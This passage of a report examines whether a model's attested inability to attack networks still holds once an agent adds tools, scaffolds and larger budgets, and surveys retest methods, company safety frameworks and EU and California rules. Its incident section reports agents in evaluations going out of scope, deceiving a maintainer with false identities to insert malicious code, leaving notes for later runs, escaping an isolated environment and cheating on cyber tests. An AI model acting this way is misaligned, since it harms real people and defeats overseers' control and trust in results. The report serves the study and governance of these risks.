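The customer in the invented example, who holds an attestation of 0 successes in 50 runs, can do much of the work without running new tests. The customer first lists what the agent has that the test did not include, then checks whether any of these additions removes the cause of the recorded failures, and compares the gain they might bring with the distance to the threshold. The customer can then carry the claim over to the agent, restrict the agent or ask for a retest.

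### What changed, and why the old runs failed

The list should cover everything outside the model's weights, including how many times the agent may try and what it can keep between attempts. For example, the builder may have raised the budget to 50 million tokens and allowed five submissions. Each of these changes could remove a particular kind of failure, and the old transcripts show whether that failure occurred.

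| What the agent adds | Failure it could remove | Sign of that failure in the old transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | The model didn't know a published attack method | It identifies the software correctly, then guesses at the attack |
| Vulnerability scanner | The model overlooked the way in | It never tries the weak service |
| Notes | The model lost track of what it had found | It repeats scans or forgets a password |
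| Check on its own work | The model submitted the wrong file | The run ends on an error that a second look would catch |
| 50 million tokens | The run ended too early | The agent is still making progress at the limit |
| Five submissions | One bad answer ended the run | The agent reads the right file but submits it in the wrong format |

If thirty of the fifty runs found the right machine and then ran out of tokens, all thirty might have succeeded with the larger budget, so the old test is compatible with a success rate of 60% or more at 50 million tokens. If no run found a way into the network, the scanner is a bigger worry than the larger budget.

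The claim would seem much more likely to hold if the model had found the weak service in every run, had a description of the flaw and plenty of tokens left, and still failed to adapt the attack, because nothing on the list obviously supplies that skill.

Removing a cause of failure doesn't mean the agent will succeed. A run that stopped at the fifth step of an attack doesn't show whether the agent could complete the sixth, so once the cause is removed, the old failure is no longer evidence either way. The customer should also consider the additions together. When Glazunov and Brand retested GPT-4 Turbo on memory corruption, tools alone and repeated attempts alone barely raised its score, but the two together raised it noticeably. If the developer won't share the transcripts or a summary of how the runs failed, the customer has to assume the additions may have removed the cause of failure.

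### What 0 out of 50 rules out

Even for the setup that the developer tested, 50 failures leave some room for success. If the true success rate per run is *q*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *q*)⁵⁰. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives the 95% upper bound:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

If the true success rate were higher than 5.8%, fifty straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero.

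An attacker can also try more than once. At a success rate of 5.8%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is about 70% (1 − 0.942²⁰). Both figures fall as the number of runs without a success grows, as the table shows.

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 20 attempts at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
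| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 5% |

The last rows get expensive for long attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network that AISI had hardened, with no planted route in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 50 runs cost about $8,400 and 1,200 runs cost about $200,000.

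The bounds apply to one network and one setup, and they assume independent runs. An agent that learns from its failures, like the one Wei and colleagues built to rewrite its own prompt, can give an attacker better results than the figures in the last column.

Partial progress can indicate how close the model came with less testing, but it takes some care to interpret. On the earlier 20-step task, a model with a 0.8 chance of completing each step finishes about 1% of the time, while a model with a 0.6 chance finishes about once in 27,000 runs. Both could easily score 0 out of 50. If the first failed step ends the run and the dangerous threshold is a 10% chance of finishing, the agent needs a chance of about 0.89 at each step, which is 9 percentage points above the better model's chance and 29 above the other's.

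The average number of completed steps makes both models look further from the threshold than they are. The better model averages about 4 of the 20 steps and the weaker one 1.5, but an agent at the threshold averages only about 7. A moderate improvement at each step would bring the better model to the threshold, though a tester who saw it average 4 steps might reasonably think it was far from dangerous. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so their numbers will differ, but testers should work out how many steps an agent at the threshold would complete on average before they call a gap large.

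### How much margin is enough?

To set a safety margin, a developer needs some idea of how much untested improvements tend to add.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure this. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as tools, prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning and ways of choosing among several answers. A 10-point gain on a maths test may not represent the same improvement in capability as a 10-point gain on a knowledge test, so they converted each technique's improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

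When a technique raises the score of a model trained with computation *C*, the researchers estimate *C*′, the computation at which a model of the same family would reach the higher score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on mathematics and factual questions. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20.

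When Davidson and colleagues had no larger model that matched the improved score, they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation. If *R* times as much computation adds *d* points and the technique adds *e* points, the gain is *R*^(*e*/*d*). In one case, 200 times as much computation added 20 points on a mathematics test and a better method of checking solutions added 8 points, so the gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

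| Technique | Task | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, mathematics, dates | More than 20 | About the same |
| Toolformer | Translation | No significant gain | About the same |
| Writing out the reasoning | Mathematics word problems | About 9 | 10 times |
| Rating 100 solutions and choosing the best | Mathematics word problems | More than 26 | 200 times |
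| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Short programming tasks | More than 10 | About 80 times |

For most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed, matching the improvement through more training would take more than 5 times the computation, and for some it would take more than 20 times. Any fine-tuning the techniques needed typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and ran none of their own, so they had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the overall picture was informative.

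The fivefold figure would make a poor safety margin because it is an average across benchmarks, and the gain on one dangerous task could be much larger. The same tools that gave a more than 20-fold gain on mathematics gave none on translation, and nobody knows in advance where an attack on a power company would fall in that range. Many of the figures are also minimums, because a small model with the technique beat a much larger one without it and was not compared with anything larger still. On the other hand, researchers tend to publish tests on which their technique does well, which makes the typical gain look too large.

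The straight-line method can also be very sensitive to the difference in score between the two models it uses. For LATS on a set of multi-step reasoning questions, the models' scores differed by 15 points, and the method gave a gain of about 400. If they had differed by 20 points, the same improvement would have given a gain of about 90.

For agents, the measure is often undefined. No amount of extra training lets a model without a shell run commands on a network, for example, so *C*′ doesn't exist for that task. Inability claims are often about tasks like this, on which the plain model scores zero. Davidson and colleagues recognised the problem and gave no figure for many of the scaffolds they reviewed. They suggested comparing agent designs instead, but there was little data for that in 2023.

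The figure works better as a minimum. If a model trained with five times the computation would probably cross the threshold, the margin is too small, because ordinary additions have often improved models as much as that extra training would.

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers test with the best techniques available and still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. They also suggested making the test easier for the model to pass, so that protective measures start before the model is dangerous. They cite Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. The model in the invented example fails its task by that standard, since the upper bound on its success rate is 5.8%. But a 10% pass mark protects only against moderate gains, and GPT-4 Turbo's gain on buffer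 overflows with Project Naptime was far larger.

### Carry over, restrict or retest

The customer can keep relying on the old claim if none of the listed additions is relevant to the recorded failures and the margin is comfortably larger than any gain the additions are likely to bring. This is easiest to establish when the agent has fewer resources than the model had in testing. If the developer tested the model with a shell, a strong scaffold and 50 million tokens, a customer-service agent that can look up orders and has 100,000 tokens needs no new hacking test.

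Restricting the agent means bringing it back within the conditions of the test. In the example, the builder could remove the scanner and the search engine, return to 2 million tokens and allow one submission. But the limits have to hold in practice. A cap on tokens per attempt does little if a user can start the agent 20 times. Leaving out a program is not enough if the agent can write its own, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it rebuilt biological design tools from published papers. Limiting which machines the agent can reach is usually safer than limiting the software it starts with.

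In every other case the agent needs a retest, and the builder may want to restrict it until the results are in. The invented attestation is clearly one of these cases, because many of the test conditions are unknown and the builder has changed nearly everything except the model.

### Running the retest

The retest should cover both the agent as the builder will deploy it and the strongest version somebody could foreseeably make from it. Testing the deployed version answers the customer's question, while testing the stronger one shows how much safety margin would remain if a user later added a tool or raised the budget. Testers need both because a more elaborate setup doesn't always perform better, as Gemini's results with a rater showed.

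For the stronger version, testers can combine the best public scaffold for similar tasks with the tools an attacker could download. The token budget should be at least as large as recent successful attacks have needed. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network used 73.1 million tokens. A test that stopped at 2 million would very probably have recorded only failures. AISI noted that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve even these results.

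The testers then tune the prompts, tools and scaffold on practice tasks and set the attested network aside. If they tuned on that network, the agent might learn its particular layout, and a success would be weak evidence about its ability on other networks. But a failure after such tuning would be stronger evidence of inability, which is why Clymer and colleagues want the model to fail even after fine-tuning on the proxy tasks. A sensible order is to tune on practice networks, test the agent on the attested network and, if it fails, tune on that network as a last check.

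After each round of practice, testers need to read the transcripts for failures that a small fix would remove, such as a command in the wrong format, a tool that returns an empty page or a scaffold that cuts off a line the model needed. They fix these and run the tasks again. If the agent fails because it misunderstands how the network is laid out, no small fix will help, and the failure counts as evidence about the model.

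Evaluators can also use the transcripts to find false successes. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has since released Transect, an open-source program that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Faults in the test can also make an agent look more capable than it is. On the hardened network, a misconfigured router let the model fake connections from inside, which gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended.

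Testers should raise the budget until neither successes nor completed steps increase. They can avoid wasting runs by doing more of them where the result is least certain. AISI's open-source tool for this, optstop, stops testing a task once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

Where possible, testers should use a helpful-only version of the model, with any filters against misuse switched off. Testers who can't get one should report refusals separately and not count them as failed attacks.

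A success in the retest shows that the agent has the capability on the tested network, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another. The paper does accept statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set, so results on 40 practice networks support a forecast for another practice network of that kind, but not for a real company's network.

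### Comparing the old scaffold with the new one

The builder may also want to know how much its scaffold adds, since a small gain would be a reason to trust the old result. The fairest way to measure this is to run the same model in both scaffolds on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget. Suppose the builder does this on 40 practice tasks, and the agent solves 9 only with the new scaffold and 2 only with the old one. On the other 29, both scaffolds succeed or both fail, so those tasks don't show which scaffold is better.

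If the scaffolds were equally good, each of the 11 remaining tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like 11 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2, in either direction, is

*p* = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) / 2¹¹ ≈ 0.065

The numbers in the bracket are how many ways 0, 1 or 2 of the 11 tasks can favour the old scaffold. Statisticians call this calculation an exact McNemar test. By the usual convention, a *p* above 0.05 is not statistically significant, so a builder might report that the new scaffold made "no significant difference".

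Treating this result as evidence of no gain would be a serious misreading. The new scaffold solves an estimated 17.5 percentage points more of the tasks (7 out of 40). A 95% interval that takes as given the number of tasks that only one scaffold solved (11) runs from about −1 to +26 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no gain to a very large one. One more task in the new scaffold's favour would have brought *p* down to 0.039.

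To apply a model's inability claim to the agent, the builder needs evidence that the gain in capability is smaller than the safety margin. Failing to detect a gain doesn't show this. The builder should set the largest acceptable gain before the test and then check whether the whole uncertainty interval for the gain lies below that limit, which is rare with 40 tasks.

### When the scaffold changes the test

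*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) set such a limit in advance. The study tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and treated a scaffold as equivalent to direct prompting if the difference was reliably within 2 points. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed the 60,112 left after exclusions.

A ReAct loop and a design with a critic each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the limit. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, separate calls to the model answer the parts, and a final call combines the answers. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the separate calls usually didn't include the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of questions, four models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, while Llama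 4 recovered nothing.

A further experiment kept the whole question in every call. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. On open-ended versions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. Whether a question was multiple-choice or open-ended mattered more, changing safety scores by about 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical questions, though some of that gap may come from the different grading methods.

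The danger in a retest is that the scaffold garbles the task, so the agent fails for a reason unrelated to its ability and the failure looks reassuring. Testers should check what text the model received at each step. They should also keep the question format fixed. In Gringras's study, models scored 9.2 points higher on a test of general knowledge when they could see answer options. A developer who replaced a multiple-choice weapons quiz with an open-ended one could mistake a similar drop for a loss of capability.

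Averages over models can also hide large effects. On a test of whether models resist agreeing with the user, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

Gringras's benchmarks measured bias, truthfulness, agreement with the user and unnecessary refusals, not dangerous capabilities. The ReAct agents had only a calculator, a text search over the prompt and a notepad, and they used a tool in about a quarter of the responses. That scaffold had a small average effect, but this is no reason to expect a small effect from giving an agent a vulnerability scanner and 50 million tokens.

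### When a test reaches real systems

A thorough retest gives a capable agent a very hard task, powerful tools and no safeguards, which can put people outside the test at risk. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the test compared two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

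In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no real-world harm from the actions.

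AISI had deliberately allowed the internet access, so the agents had not broken out of the test environment. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, and its monitoring wasn't designed to watch the runs live. Some prompts were also misconfigured and implied that the task had no solution within its intended scope. But agents in other runs went out of scope even with the instructions they needed, so the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

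One agent left public messages with directions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The 5.8% bound assumes that nothing carries over between runs, but open internet access can break that assumption without the testers noticing.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it reported that it had made the three changes it promised after the incident and could resume most of its testing:

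- Tighter network controls, with internet access now something that a team must justify and no longer a default.
- Monitoring during each run that can flag or block actions outside the task.
- A review of how it designs tests, including checks that the intended solution works and limits set in advance on what an agent could do if it went out of scope.

Other evaluators had similar incidents. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. In a test that Irregular ran for OpenAI, the model was told it had no internet access, but it did. A fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. Irregular traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one fault in one scenario, fixed it and notified the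 people affected. It has also described further work on documenting its setups and rechecking its test environments.

Tighter rules on internet access would not have prevented every incident. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, the environment was meant to be isolated, but the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software that handled package downloads. They reached Hugging Face's live systems.

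SC Media's commentary argues that evaluators should record the exact configuration behind each test, so that a customer can check months later whether a faulty setup affected its runs. The same record would help someone who holds an inability claim. If the evaluator later discovers that a prompt was wrong or a tool was broken, the holder can check how many of the 50 failures came from that setup and recalculate the upper bound without them. If 10 did, the remaining 40 failures give an upper bound of 7.2%.

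## What company frameworks and laws require when a model is given tools

A proper retest takes money and, ideally, a helpful-only version of the model, which usually only the developer can supply. Whether anyone has to retest the model depends largely on who added the tools. If the developer adds them, company frameworks and EU rules can require a new assessment. If an outside agent builder adds the same tools, the builder generally has no duty to repeat the developer's tests, and the developer often has to act only if it learns that the risk has changed.

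Many of these rules began as voluntary promises in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which companies explain how they test their models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. California and the EU have since turned parts of these promises into formal duties, but they leave much of the detail to the companies.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with agents explicitly. It covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless OpenAI has already addressed the risks at that threshold in a Safeguards Report, its record of the protective measures and how well they work. OpenAI gives four examples:

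- Every frontier model that it plans to release.
- Any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's own staff use.
- Any significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as significant new features, fine-tuning by customers or the release of the weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.
- Any incremental update or distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

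A new scaffold could fall under the second example and a new tool under the third. OpenAI would then run its automated tests and send the results to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the system has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a system, the group also decides that.

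The second example is partly circular, because whether OpenAI has to test an agent depends partly on whether the agent substantially advances the frontier, and OpenAI can't be sure of that until somebody tests it. The general rule reduces this problem because it requires only a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. A different scaffold made such a difference to GPT-6 Astra's puzzle-game score that OpenAI could hardly call a large gain from a scaffold implausible. The bigger worry is a change that looks minor, such as a larger token budget or notes that carry over between runs, because staff may never refer it to the group.

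Some thresholds refer to tools directly. One way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, with tools but without human help. In biology, one way is to complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat once it is connected to tools and equipment. A claim that a model is below Critical is therefore a claim about the model with tools, and tests without tools can't support it. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* because of what the model could do "with the right tools and access".

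A new tool can also undermine a safeguard without making the model more skilled. OpenAI lists arguments it might use to show that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, could not cause severe harm. One is that restricted permissions deny the model the output channels it would need. If OpenAI relied on that argument and then let the model run commands on live servers, it would need a new Safeguards Report even if every capability score stayed the same.

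All four examples are about OpenAI's own deployments. OpenAI tries to anticipate what outside developers could build by testing with the best available scaffolds, the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the weights, it should also fine-tune the model for these tests. This would be a strong test by the standard used earlier for inability claims. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, and it promises to watch for better elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". It sets no deadline and doesn't say how large a gain would require a retest, so if an outside scaffold doubled a model's success rate, OpenAI would have to decide whether to retest.

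In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI promises to "evolve" the framework so that it better reflects future models and the environments they operate in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the plan as a rewrite. Two weeks later, when OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

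OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model runs with tools. Previously, it concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and its largest reinforcement-learning runs, and did not monitor every run that used tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to a run's computing cost. Monitoring may stop an agent in the middle of an attack, but it doesn't measure what the agent could do with its new tools, so it can't show that the model still lacks a dangerous capability.

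OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises the company's safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release. Agent builders make their additions in that last stage.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) relies mainly on scheduled reports. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, with evidence about their capabilities and the measures that limit the risk. Each report describes the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic added a powerful tool to one of its products, the next Risk Report should account for the added risk, but the policy doesn't clearly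 require Anthropic to rerun its old capability tests with the new tool.

Between these reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. On the most natural reading, giving new tools to a model that is already public doesn't count, because Anthropic isn't releasing a model. The second is when Anthropic determines that a model in use inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those it has analysed publicly. It then has 30 days to publish an analysis. This second requirement depends on risk, so a new scaffold or wider access could trigger it without any change to the weights.

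Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive people on their own. A model below this threshold as a chatbot could cross it after engineers connect it to the company's training systems. An attestation about the model alone would not account for this change, because the threshold also depends on where and how people use the model.

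Earlier versions of the policy tied retesting more closely to elicitation. The first, from 2023, set a three-month interval and gave figures for how much computation testers should use on elicitation and how large a safety buffer to leave. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a requirement for a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of "post-training enhancements". Davidson and colleagues use the same term for the techniques they surveyed, including tools and scaffolds. Under that rule, six months of improvements to a model's tools and scaffolds could be enough to require a new assessment, even without further training.

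Version 3.4 has no equivalent rule, and it mentions elicitation only in its list of past changes. A Risk Report is due at least every six months anyway, which limits the loss. But a holder of an attestation can no longer cite a passage in the policy that requires new tests when elicitation improves.

Anthropic had a good reason to extend its testing interval from three months to six. According to its review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished one round of tests three days late because teams were still improving their elicitation. Some tests also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but it extended the interval to avoid rushed work. A strict deadline for retesting after every new tool could also lead to many rushed tests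 that each support only a weak claim.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it seeks to equip models with scaffolding and other additions during testing, so that the results also apply to systems other people are likely to build. The company also sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level, low enough to give a warning before the model could reach that level between two rounds of tests. This threshold works like the safety buffer that Buhl and colleagues proposed, and it has the same weakness if one new tool brings a very large gain.

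METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that only seven companies' policies address elicitation: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. METR lists Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA as also having policies on deployment safeguards, but those policies may set no standard for the scaffold and budget used in testing. A customer whose agent runs on a model from one of those five should ask what scaffold and budget were behind any claim that the model lacks a capability.

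### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused.

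The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to model providers, but one of its opening principles also covers the agent. Providers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the architecture of the system around the model, other software that people may integrate it into, and the computing power available when it runs. This report calls the first two the scaffold and the tools, and the third largely determines the token budget.

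Appendix 3.2 applies the principle to testing. Providers must use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in each risk scenario. They must also match the expected context of use, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. That context includes the systems into which the provider plans to integrate the model. It also includes systems that people already build on similar models, if the provider knows about them and can't rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way. A provider may therefore have to test its model with a popular outside scaffold, but not with one that its builders keep secret.

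Each provider gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update this report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or affordances (the means it has to act) through further training, access to additional tools or more computing power when it runs. Another example is a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into AI systems. Among the rules discussed here, this is the clearest statement that additional tools and computing power can make an old assessment out of date.

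The deadline depends on who makes the change. A provider that deliberately changes the model in one of these ways must finish the new assessment and update the report before offering the result in the EU. Otherwise, it must do so within a reasonable time after becoming aware of the problem. In the invented example, a developer that put the vulnerability scanner and the 50-million-token budget into its own product would have to reassess before launch if the additions materially weakened its case. If the outside builder adds them, the developer must still reassess, but only once it has grounds to think that its case no longer holds. The Code doesn't require the builder to tell the developer about the additions.

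OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU, and the framework makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for following the Code. The general test for updating a Model Report is the same as in the Code, but the examples are narrower. They cover further training, serious incidents, and uses or integrations "into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk, but not additional tools, more computing power, or integrations into other companies' systems. Because these are only examples, OpenAI would still have to act if an outsider's agent clearly undermined its reasoning. However, a staff member who worked only from the list could easily miss such a case.

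The regular check differs in a similar way. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The Code's version of the first exception also requires that the model's affordances are unchanged. Someone who takes "capabilities" to mean what the weights can do might decide that a model with new tools needs no update under OpenAI's wording, though it would need one under the Code's.

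OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The framework does commit OpenAI, when it records why it finds a model's risks acceptable, to include the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. This commitment is more useful to the holder of an attestation. A customer could ask whether use in an agent like the builder's is one of those conditions.

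### When does an agent builder become a model provider?

The builder would take on the developer's duties in the EU if the law treated it as the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

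If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company that fine-tunes it becomes a provider only when the fine-tuning takes more than 10²⁶ operations. Writing a scaffold or connecting a search engine uses no training computation, so an agent builder who does only this stays below the limit however much more capable the agent becomes. Running the agent for 50 million tokens doesn't count toward the limit either, because that computation doesn't train the model.

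Training computation is easy to count, which makes the rule clear, but it is a poor measure of how much an addition changes what a model can do. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed often improved a model greatly, and any fine-tuning they needed typically used far less than a third of the original training computation. Even a builder who fine-tunes the model to use its new tools will therefore usually fall outside the rule.

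The guidelines describe one case in which a builder becomes a model's provider just by integrating the model into a system. This happens when the developer has clearly excluded the model from the EU market but the builder sells the system there anyway. The builder would then need its own evidence about the model, because the developer has no EU duty to supply any.

The AI Act also regulates AI systems, and an agent is usually one. But the heaviest duties depend on a system's intended purpose, such as selecting job applicants or operating critical infrastructure. These duties don't require the builder of a general office agent to check whether the agent can now break into a company network.

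### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

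Under SB 53, developers largely decide whether a new tool makes a model "substantially modified." The law doesn't define the phrase, but it requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough for a new report. A developer could argue that a scaffold never qualifies because the weights stay the same, or it could decide that any addition qualifies if it might carry the system over a capability threshold. The second reading fits the purpose of these reports better, but the law doesn't require it.

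The company frameworks help only a little. OpenAI uses its governance framework to comply with SB 53, but promises to update Model Reports only for models that fall under the EU's AI Act. For California, the closest passage is the optional one about lighter tests. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance document rather than in its scaling policy. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would have developers update their system cards when they have "substantially modified" a model, which leaves the same question open.

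The wording of a framework matters because SB 53 imposes monetary penalties on companies that break their framework's commitments, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. A promise to retest a model after adding tools would therefore be enforceable, but a company that made no such promise would not break its framework by skipping the retest. The law could discourage companies from making precise promises about scaffolds, although I know of no evidence that it has.

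Enforcement is also uncertain. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a particular problem for scaffolds, because outsiders usually notice a new model but may never learn that a company has given an old one a larger budget and better tools.

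SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. If a company assesses an agent it uses internally, the state should receive a summary even if the company has not released the agent.

An agent builder who has never trained a frontier model has no duty to report under SB 53. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, gives similar advice to businesses that only use or buy tools based on such models, but suggests they use the developers' disclosures to check their suppliers. The customer in the invented example could reasonably look in the transparency report for the missing details about scaffolds and budgets.

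New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the question of what counts as a substantial modification is likely to come up there too.

### Who has to reassess after an addition

The table assumes that the weights stay the same and that somebody adds only tools, a scaffold or a larger budget.

| Instrument | The model developer makes the addition | Someone else makes the addition |
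|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | OpenAI must assess the system if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no Safeguards Report addresses. | The builder has no duty. OpenAI reassesses its evaluations "as needed" as elicitation improves. |
| Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must reassess and update its report if the addition materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. | The same test applies to OpenAI, but its examples mention only its own systems. It also checks its most capable models every six months. |
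| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | Anthropic covers the risk in its next Risk Report, at most six months after the last. A large enough increase in risk from an internal model requires an analysis within 30 days. | The builder has no duty. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports continue, but outside additions don't trigger an extra one. |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer must reassess before it offers the change in the EU, if the change materially undermines its case. | The developer must reassess within a reasonable time once it has grounds to believe that its case no longer holds. The builder has no duty. |
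| Commission guidelines | The developer remains the provider. | The builder doesn't become a provider, because it has used no training computation. The exception is a model that its developer has excluded from the EU. |
| California's SB 53 | The developer must publish a new report if, by its own published criteria, it has substantially modified the model. | A builder that has never trained a frontier model has no duty, and the addition doesn't clearly create one for the developer. |

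## Who should retest, and what the new attestation should say

These rules generally don't require an outside builder to retest its agent, but somebody still has to run the test. There are good arguments for giving the job to the developer, the builder or an outside assessor, and a serious objection to each choice.

### The case for the developer

The developer can test the model most thoroughly because it has the weights, a version that doesn't refuse requests, the staff who trained the model and enough computing power for long runs. Everyone who builds on the model can also use the developer's results. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) report in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year. If every builder had to write a safety case, there might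 be too few experts to write them well and too few regulators to read them carefully.

Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by writing a scaffold for it. They expect that the law will have to require the original developers to address the risks of such modifications. An original developer could leave a buffer in its safety case for likely additions, and state in its licence when a downstream developer has probably exceeded that buffer. Williams and colleagues concede that no developer can predict every modification.

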